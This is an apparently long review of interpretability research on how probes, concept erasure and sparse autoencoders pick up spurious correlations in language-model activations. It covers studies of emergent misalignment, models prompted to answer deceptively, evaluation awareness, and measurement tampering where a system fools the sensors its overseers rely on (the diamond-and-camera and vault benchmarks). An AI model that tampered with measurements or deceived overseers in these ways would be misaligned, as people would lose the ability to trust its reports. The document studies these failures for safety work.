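| A | 1 | 1 | female |
| B | 3 | −1 | female |
| C | −1 | −1 | male |
| D | −3 | 1 | male |

The sign of g always matches the right answer. The sign of p matches it for A and C but not for B and D, so profession is unrelated to gender across the whole set.

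Many training methods find the boundary with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only g has a margin of 1, because A and C are one unit from its boundary. A probe that uses (g + p)/√2 gives A and B a score of √2 and C and D a score of −√2, so its margin is about 1.41. These methods therefore choose the second probe, although it gives profession as much weight as gender. Including profession increases the distance from the boundary for A and C, and B and D were far enough from the original boundary that they can be closer to the new one without reducing the margin.

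Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the nuisance separates the examples nearest the boundary of the correct probe, even if it doesn't predict the rest. The proof covers methods that maximise the margin. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on perfectly separable data. Balancing the training set removed most of the systematic effect in Klein's experiment, but in this example the set is already balanced and the probe still uses profession.

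### Erasing a concept

If a probe can find the direction of an unwanted concept, it might seem possible to delete that direction from the activations. This is *concept erasure*. In a common version, a researcher trains a probe for the unwanted concept, takes its direction w, scaled to length 1, and replaces each activation vector h with

h − (w · h)w.

The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until no probe can find the concept.

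The method depends on w being the right direction. In the example with four people, the gender probe's direction is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it changes the profession coordinate from p to (p − g)/2. A and D both had a profession score of 1, but now score 0 and 2. This difference comes entirely from gender. A classifier that had judged professions fairly would treat A and D differently after the erasure. Only one direction remains, so a second round of erasure would delete everything.

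Kumar and colleagues tested for this damage in networks trained on real and artificial text. They first trained classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so erasing it should have made no difference. On artificial sentences, repeated erasure eventually reduced every classifier to chance accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the unwanted concept was negation, the same thing happened at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the task and the unwanted concept were correlated.

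Stopping erasure as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In one run on the artificial sentences, changing the unwanted attribute at that point altered the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure. Some experiments erase a concept and treat a loss of accuracy as evidence that the model had been using it. That inference would be wrong for these classifiers, which lost accuracy even though they did not use the erased concept.

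Another method trains the network and a probe against each other, so that the network learns activations from which the probe can't predict the concept. Kumar and colleagues found that this reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. The probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the method worked, because if the task label matches the concept 80% of the time, a probe can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy from legitimate task features alone.

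Klein used a more careful form of erasure before training a probe for occupation. Klein took the difference between the average activations of male and female surgeons, and did the same for nurses. Each difference gives a direction for gender, and occupation should contribute little to it because both groups have the same occupation. Klein removed both directions before fitting the logistic probe.

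The table shows CF_N at ρ = 0.9 for the probe each rule selects. In the last column, each rule can also select a probe trained after erasure.

| | Highest decodability | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CEBaB, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BiasBios, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| BiasBios, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
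| Amazon negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Amazon first person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Amazon first person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

An erased probe had the highest conflict score every time, and the average loss of decodability was at most 0.007. Erasure helped in every setting, but on CEBaB, changing what a review said about the food still moved Qwen's service score by a third of the class gap.

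Like Group DRO, this form of erasure and the conflict score work only if someone has named the nuisance and some examples break the correlation. Here those examples are female surgeons and male nurses, and at ρ = 0.9 a training sample of 2,000 biographies contains about 100 of each.

### Probes trained without the concept

Researchers seldom know the whole list of nuisances, so it would be useful to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from correlated features in general. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a way to do this for images. They used activations from ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object they did the following:

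1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran the probe on other pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a second probe to recognise those 50 mistakes, with no example of the object itself.
4. They tested both probes on new pictures with and without the object.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A horse probe trained without any pictures of horses, only pictures that an earlier probe had mistaken for horses, would typically do nearly as well as an ordinary one. Probes trained without the object still achieved more than three-quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

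The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary probes depend heavily on correlated features. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy is, because the second probe was trained on pictures selected using the first, and so would partly resemble it whatever the first had learned.

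Small training sets probably made the problem worse. The activations had far more dimensions than the number of training pictures, and the probes could separate the 100 pictures perfectly for all 148 objects. Many directions would have separated them equally well, and the data gave no basis for choosing the one for the object.

To see what the probes had learned, the researchers generated images that strongly activate them. The images for the ordinary car probe contained road and vegetation, which largely disappeared when the researchers subtracted the part of the car probe's direction that it shared with the second probe. For buildings, the ordinary probe often relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps as a way of detecting sky.

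Two changes to the training made the probes match their objects more closely. Giving each feature the same weight everywhere in the picture made the reliance on corners much less common. The second change was to train the probe on outlines of the object, so that it learns which part of the picture is the car as well as whether there is one. Probes trained this way responded to shiny metal more than to roads. But outlines only help with correlated features that lie outside them. If every car in the training set were red, the probe could still rely on the paint, because the paint is inside the outline.

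### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels, so misleading labels can't affect it, but it can still combine two concepts in one feature if they usually occur together in its training texts. Using generated sentences, Mueller and colleagues compared probes with several kinds of autoencoder as they increased the correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science as a subject.

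Each method was scored by finding, for every concept, the single feature or probe whose output correlates most strongly with it. The score is the average of these correlations, measured on test sentences in which all the concepts were independent. A score of 1 means that each concept has its own feature that tracks it perfectly.

Scores for both probes and SpADE, an autoencoder designed for concepts with irregular shapes in activation space, stayed steady until the training correlation reached about 0.5, and then got worse. The probes started well ahead of every autoencoder and stayed ahead up to a correlation of 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend probes when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

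The autoencoders scored low because each concept was spread over many features, even though most features responded to only one concept. It generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible. A researcher who picks the one feature that best matches "positive sentiment" will probably get one that responds to only some of the positive sentences. The same study found that changing a feature that responds to a single concept can also affect other concepts.

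The exception was the autoencoder trained on differences between paired sentences, called a *sparse shift autoencoder*. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) designed it to describe each difference with as few features as possible (*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*).

For example, an autoencoder could represent two concepts a and b separately or through the mixtures u = a + b and v = a − b. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in a, a third only in b, and a third in both, by unrelated amounts. Describing the difference within a pair using a and b takes one number for the first two kinds of pair and two for the third, an average of 1.33. Using u and v, it takes two numbers for every pair, because changing either concept changes both mixtures. The requirement to use few features therefore selects a and b.

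The extra assumption is that, for any two concepts a and b, some pairs of texts change a but not b, and others do the reverse. Joshi and colleagues allow concepts to be correlated and many to change at once. But if a and b always changed together by the same amount, a single feature could represent both changes with one number per pair, so the method would merge them.

It did as well at a correlation of 1.0 as at zero probably because the concepts in Mueller and colleagues' experiment weren't completely correlated in the strict sense. To link science with positive sentiment, the researchers made more of the science sentences positive, but they kept the three kinds of sentiment equally common in all other subjects. Even if every science sentence was positive, so were about a third of the rest. A positive science sentence and a positive fantasy sentence differ in subject but not sentiment,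 and two fantasy sentences can differ in sentiment but not subject. The theory requires such pairs. If positive sentiment had appeared only in science sentences, the data would have contained no such pairs for these two concepts, and the guarantee wouldn't have applied.

The proof also assumes that the model represents each concept as a direction, and that the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are varying concepts. In practice, nobody knows how many concepts vary. When Joshi and colleagues used more features than concepts, the recovery score, calculated in much the same way, fell from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76.

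Their own test with correlated concepts used English words paired with French or German translations. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the new method scored 0.90, a linear probe 0.77 and a large public autoencoder 0.58. On activations from the smaller Pythia-70M, the new method scored 0.71 and the public autoencoder 0.70. Labelled probes did much better than the new method on Gemma's activations for examples of sycophancy (1.00 to 0.71) and of refusing requests (0.90 to 0.62).

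## Changing the representation to see which concept does the work

Klein's edits changed only the text, so they show which concept a probe's score tracks, but not whether the model uses that concept. To find out which concepts a model uses, researchers change its activations and run the rest of the network.

Suppose a network stores two numbers for each photograph, a for the animal and g for the ground, and outputs "cow" whenever a is positive. A probe can read the ground perfectly from g, and the probe's score will change whenever someone edits the grass. But setting g to zero never changes the network's output, because the output depends only on a.

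Besides steering, researchers use *ablation*, which removes a feature or direction, and *activation swapping*, often called patching. To swap activations, they run the network on two inputs and copy one component's value from one run into the other.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the effect of a swap as

m(x, with component a set to its value for x′) − m(x),

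where m is a number calculated from the model's output. For example, x could be "The teacher", x′ "The teachers", and m the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If copying one feature from the plural run raises m, that feature helps the model choose the verb.

A change in the output doesn't by itself show that the model used the concept, because Kumar and colleagues showed that erasing a concept can ruin a classifier that never used it. Careful researchers therefore also remove random features or directions for comparison, and check that the model still gives coherent answers.

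### Concepts that a probe can read but the model may not use

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked in each of three language models for a direction that predicts capitulation (the model abandoning its answer), then ablated it. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest direction predicted capitulation significantly better than chance. Three directions from three different models can't establish a threshold, as the paper acknowledges, but they show that statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a direction affects the model's behavior.

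A direction can also be excellent for reading a concept but poor for changing it. Suppose the activations are (c + z, z), where c is the concept and z is something unrelated. The best probe has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels z and leaves c. But adding (1, −1) raises c by 2 and also lowers z by 1. To change only c, we have to add (1, 0), which is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the probe direction and the difference in averages as the two ends of one family of directions, which differ in how much they discount variation within each class.

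In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that the model does use. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "true" or "false". A published truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the answers.

They then asked which features were responsible. A sparse autoencoder splits the probe's score into contributions:

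w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ),

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. One ranking ordered the features by the size of w · dᵢ, their alignment with the probe. Another ordered them by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features on the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed 16 features at a time.

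| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the best-aligned features moved the probe's score three times as far as removing the features high on both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The features in the top row had the largest effect on both the probe and the model, which complicates the paper's title. Alignment doesn't depend on fᵢ, so a feature can point along the probe's direction but rarely be active. The study is therefore mainly a warning against inferring a model's mechanism from a probe's weights. It covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

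Removing the features high on both rankings changed 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". The model had originally answered "true" 710 times, so there were more "true" answers to change, but they also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for "false" answers. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing these features did not make the model more honest. The features affect the answer, but this pattern would also fit features that simply favour the word "true".

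### Steering one concept and changing several

Judged by correlation, most features in Mueller and colleagues' sparse autoencoders responded to a single concept. Mueller and colleagues then tested whether steering them would change a single concept. For each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activation in training. Probes on the model's final layer measured the change in the log-odds of every value. The *selectivity* of a feature is

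size of the change in its own value / total size of the changes in values of other concepts.

The four concepts have 11 values in total, so the denominator is the sum of seven to nine changes. A feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, and a perfectly selective feature's score would have no upper limit. The table gives the average selectivity when two of the concepts had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 in the autoencoder's training data.

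| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to about three and a half times the intended one. Steering usually raised the intended value, and a few features scored much higher than average, up to 1.29. But the sparse shift autoencoder, which had recovered the concepts about equally well at every level of correlation, was no more selective than the others overall. Correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity.

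One possible reason is that the researchers chose features by how well they detect a concept in the input. They cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between such features and the ones that control the concept in the output. The extreme setting of five times a feature's highest activation may also have contributed, since it could put the network in a state absent from the final-layer probes' training data.

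Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). They call such non-interacting features *disjoint*, but disjoint features aren't necessarily selective. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, while another raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both raises them by 2.5 and 4, the features are disjoint, even though each changes both concepts.

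The additivity helps predict the combined effect of several interventions, but it is not evidence that any of them changes only the intended concept. To establish that, a researcher has to list the other concepts and measure them after each intervention.

### Choosing the concept by inspecting features

Normally, a person shows which of two coinciding concepts they meant by labelling inputs on which the concepts disagree. In *SHIFT*, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the person judges the classifier's internal features instead:

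1. A program estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each sparse-autoencoder feature were zero, and lists the features with the largest effects.
2. A person inspects each listed feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a training set from BiasBios that contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, and SHIFT's first step listed 67 features. They judged 55 of these irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, where a classifier that ignored gender would predict gender correctly 50% of the time.

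| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced labels, although it used no labels that distinguish profession from gender. In the fourth row, a program used such labels to find the 55 features that matter most for predicting gender. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average and better on the worst group.

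The person supplied information that the training set lacked. They knew that profession was the intended concept, and they could recognise a gender feature because they inspected it on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text in which many women aren't nurses. SHIFT therefore still depends on inputs that separate the two concepts, but nobody has to label them for the task.

The method also depends on features that people can interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Their autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a person can't inspect a cue that lies in that unexplained part. Gender is a favourable case because it often shows in single words such as "she". Marks and colleagues hope to use the approach where human approval and desirable behaviour lead to the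 same training labels. I expect features for those two concepts to be much harder to tell apart by reading examples.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied a similar idea to training language models. In their method, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), someone labels directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. The program removes those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

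Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) use *emergent misalignment* as their test case in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. A language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, but this largely disappears when the training data present the same code as teaching material. They explain this by saying that two concepts coincide in the original data, where every example fits both "write insecure code" and "act like someone who is hiding an attack".

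The paper compares its own method, GRASP, with two versions of CAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of the held-out tasks. A high figure on this measure means the model learned the task.

| Method | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
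| CAFT with sparse-autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Both versions of CAFT reduced the harmful answers but also reduced performance on the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation deletes a concept the model may need. They argue that the aim should be to stop training from strengthening the link between that concept and the task. GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting change to each weight matrix. It then restarts fine-tuning and removes that pattern from every update.

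GRASP doesn't require anyone to label a concept, but it assumes that the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. If the task itself produced the strongest pattern, GRASP would block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it, which still requires human judgement.

Their objection to ablation also has mixed support. On a model trained to give bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers elsewhere from 2.7% to 0.5%, while their own variant of CAFT reduced them only to 1.3%. But the variant followed the medical task better than GRASP, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28, so removing the direction from the activations hadn't damaged performance on the task.

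Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model read identical responses after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention did not separate the unwanted concept from the intended one.

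Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, choose features by their effects rather than their apparent meaning. They keep a feature only if steering it makes a normal model give harmful answers and steering it the other way makes a misaligned model give fewer. They then fine-tune with a penalty for strengthening those features beyond their original level. Across six narrow tasks, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, and performance on the tasks fell by about 4%.

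This selection also relies on inputs that distinguish the concepts. The researchers needed a model that was already misaligned and 44 prompts that revealed the misalignment, so they had to know about the problem beforehand. The protection also weakened as training continued, apparently because the model began using other features or layers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked a direction found with labels: harmful answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two.

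### What a feature seems to mean

SHIFT relies on a person to read texts that activate a feature and name what they have in common, but two concepts can coincide in those texts too.

Suppose a feature's activation is the sum of two quantities, how medical a text is and how much it is about a woman. Hospital notes are all medical, so someone who inspects the feature on them will find that the top examples are about women, and the feature will seem to stand for "female". Someone who inspects it on biographies of women will find doctors and nurses at the top and call it "medicine". In the classifier that tells professors from nurses, the first person would remove the feature and the second would keep it.

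In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that individual neurons in BERT, and directions combining several neurons, could appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something more complicated. They called this an interpretability illusion. One cause was that each common text data set covers only a narrow part of the language, so they recommended testing any interpretation on several data sets.

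Marks and colleagues had some protection, because they also looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed a feature. But they inspected the features on the Pile, and a feature can behave differently on biographies, as some of Li and colleagues' attention heads did between training and test strings.

Directions built from contrasting prompts have the same weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions for "evaluation awareness", a model's sense that someone is testing it. The usual method takes the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, put the same tasks in all of them, and built a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs.

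Directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, and most of the rest was specific to a single wording of either the test prompt or the ordinary prompt. A researcher who checked a direction by collecting more tasks would therefore find it very stable, even though it might mainly reflect the wording.

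Prompt wording can also change a study's conclusion. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the prompts. It was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Another problem is that a classifier that only counts words can separate the standard test set's two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël recommends reporting a separate score for each of many wordings, and estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine.

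Noël didn't test whether any of these directions affects a model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) ran such a test on misalignment directions, which earlier work had found to be similar across several training sets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction extracted from that model reduced misalignment. Removing a direction extracted from a copy trained on insecure code increased it. Both were called misalignment directions, so a researcher who relied on the name could have made the model more misaligned.

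Researchers can also test a person's judgements as a group by removing features the person would discard and, separately, the same number of features they would keep. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) did this while fine-tuning a medical language model. Blocking features judged to be artefacts of the records improved the model's predictions, and blocking the same number judged relevant to mortality made them worse. This is good evidence that the judgements were informative overall, but the test could miss a few wrongly named features in either group.

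## Separating truth from what people would believe

In the cases so far, a person who saw the right input, such as a cow on sand, could easily label it and so show which concept was meant. The problem is harder when the intended concept is "this is true" and the alternative is "a person would believe this", because the two differ only when people are mistaken, and then the labels people give are wrong.

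### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault would show if a possible plan were carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond seems safe. But some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

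To predict the video correctly, the predictor must track such interference in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter* to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computation. People can supply answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of those answers right. One is a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond, and the other is a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

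| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can a person check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | there | there | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera still shows it | gone | there | no |

The third row is a distinguishing input, but someone who labels it from the video will write "there". Adding it to the training set would therefore favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Mistakes in the ordinary training data have the same effect. If the labellers are fooled in 1% of cases, the direct translator's answers will differ from 1% of the labels, while the human simulator's will match them all.

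Installing more cameras makes people harder to fool, but the rival concept then becomes "a person watching all the cameras would think so". Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training would find the direct translator anyway, since the predictor already has to model the situation. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and if the direct translator and its rival both fit every label, which one training produces depends only on the inductive bias of the training method.

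### Looking for truth without labels

If people's labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
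2. Record the language model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the trivial difference between the two words.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is.

The probe has no correct answers to learn from. It minimises the average, over all questions, of

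[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01. For 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25, and for 0.9 and 0.9 it is 0.64 + 0.81.

On ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

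The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever assignment was more accurate, which still takes a very small amount of information from the labels.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore achieves the same loss as a perfect probe for truth.

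The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent every such property or that training would find it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews, then applied CCS and two simpler methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. One of the simpler methods finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and the other sorts them into two clusters.

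In the first experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two simpler methods mostly detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

In a less artificial version, the prompt stated the opinion, again chosen at random, of a character called Alice, whom it described as an expert everyone copies. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's verdict. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

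Farquhar and colleagues point out that even this result has two possible explanations. The probe may have tracked Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a loss enforcing more kinds of consistency would avoid the problem, because representing what many different people believe is useful to a capable language model, and a person's beliefs can be consistent without being true. More consistency conditions would rule out "Banana", but probably not "what an informed reader would think", which is again the human simulator.

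### Where label-free methods stand now

Newer methods use more of the model's knowledge than a single direction captures. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small. But the method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When a hidden rule defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

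In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data closer to the intended uses, and none worked reliably. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random.

| Feature added to a random solution | Typical change in accuracy |
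|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | a fall of more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | within 5 points |
| A different tense | within 2 points |

Agreement with a person hurt performance the most, which is a problem for separating truth from belief. The prompt asked whether each statement about politics was accurate, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

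In these data sets, the solution that the character endorses is wrong half the time, so there is no misleading correlation between endorsement and correctness. The data are already a good designed shift, but without labels they don't show which of the two features a method should follow. With the diversification methods described earlier, a person makes that choice. A few labels would be enough to separate agreement from correctness in school maths, but separating truth from human belief requires labels for the examples that people get wrong.

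The methods were also about as confident on questions of political values as on maths. Canavan and colleagues tried averaging many probes and combining label-free training with labels from easier tasks, but both helped only partly. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Hiding an answer that the experimenters know

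Researchers can study the problem by constructing cases in which they know the truth but withhold it from the method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four such data sets. In the simplest, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements then check whether the vault seems to contain a diamond by testing for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in its description.

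There are 5,000 *trusted* training programs, in which all three measurements are correct, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones. Among the untrusted programs,

- 40% are real positives, in which all the measurements report a diamond and it is there,
- 10% are fake positives, in which all the measurements report a diamond and it is gone,
- 35% have three negative measurements, and
- 15% have measurements that disagree.

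The method receives the programs and the measurements but not the truth. It is scored by its AUROC at distinguishing real positives from fake ones. "The diamond is there" and "all the measurements indicate that it is" agree on every trusted program, so the two candidates are the same as in the vault with the camera.

One of the more successful methods uses the programs whose measurements disagree. The disagreement shows that something has gone wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the truth. Roger and colleagues train a probe to distinguish these programs from the trusted ones, then apply it to programs with three positive measurements. The probe should work if complete tampering leaves traces in the activations similar to those of partial tampering.

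Four methods clearly beat the simplest ones on the diamond programs, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a classifier trained with the true labels. The other data sets were harder. In stories about an AI system that has to earn a profit and may mislead its auditors, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on trusted stories ranked fake successes above real ones. On programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method did better than the simplest.

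That last failure may have occurred because the model did not know the answers, rather than because of a problem with identification. The model could barely predict the test results, and even a classifier trained with true labels did badly. The probe for disagreement also needs examples of failed tampering, and the data set contains none. Success on the diamond programs therefore depends on the favourable condition that some tampering attempts fail visibly and resemble the ones that succeed. In a real case, people would see the failures but could not directly check the resemblance.

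In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Methods that examined the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its output.

### Models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers in known contexts. They fine-tuned 8 language models on each of 12 tasks, making 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". On the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains "Bob".

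The researchers train a probe only on Alice's prompts, where "the correct answer" and "what the model will say" are the same. They then test it on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. The measure is

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where all three are AUROCs. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

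The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of "yes" and "no" versions, recovered 89% of the gap. Most probes on the middle layers followed the truth, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at its best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments where those labels were available.

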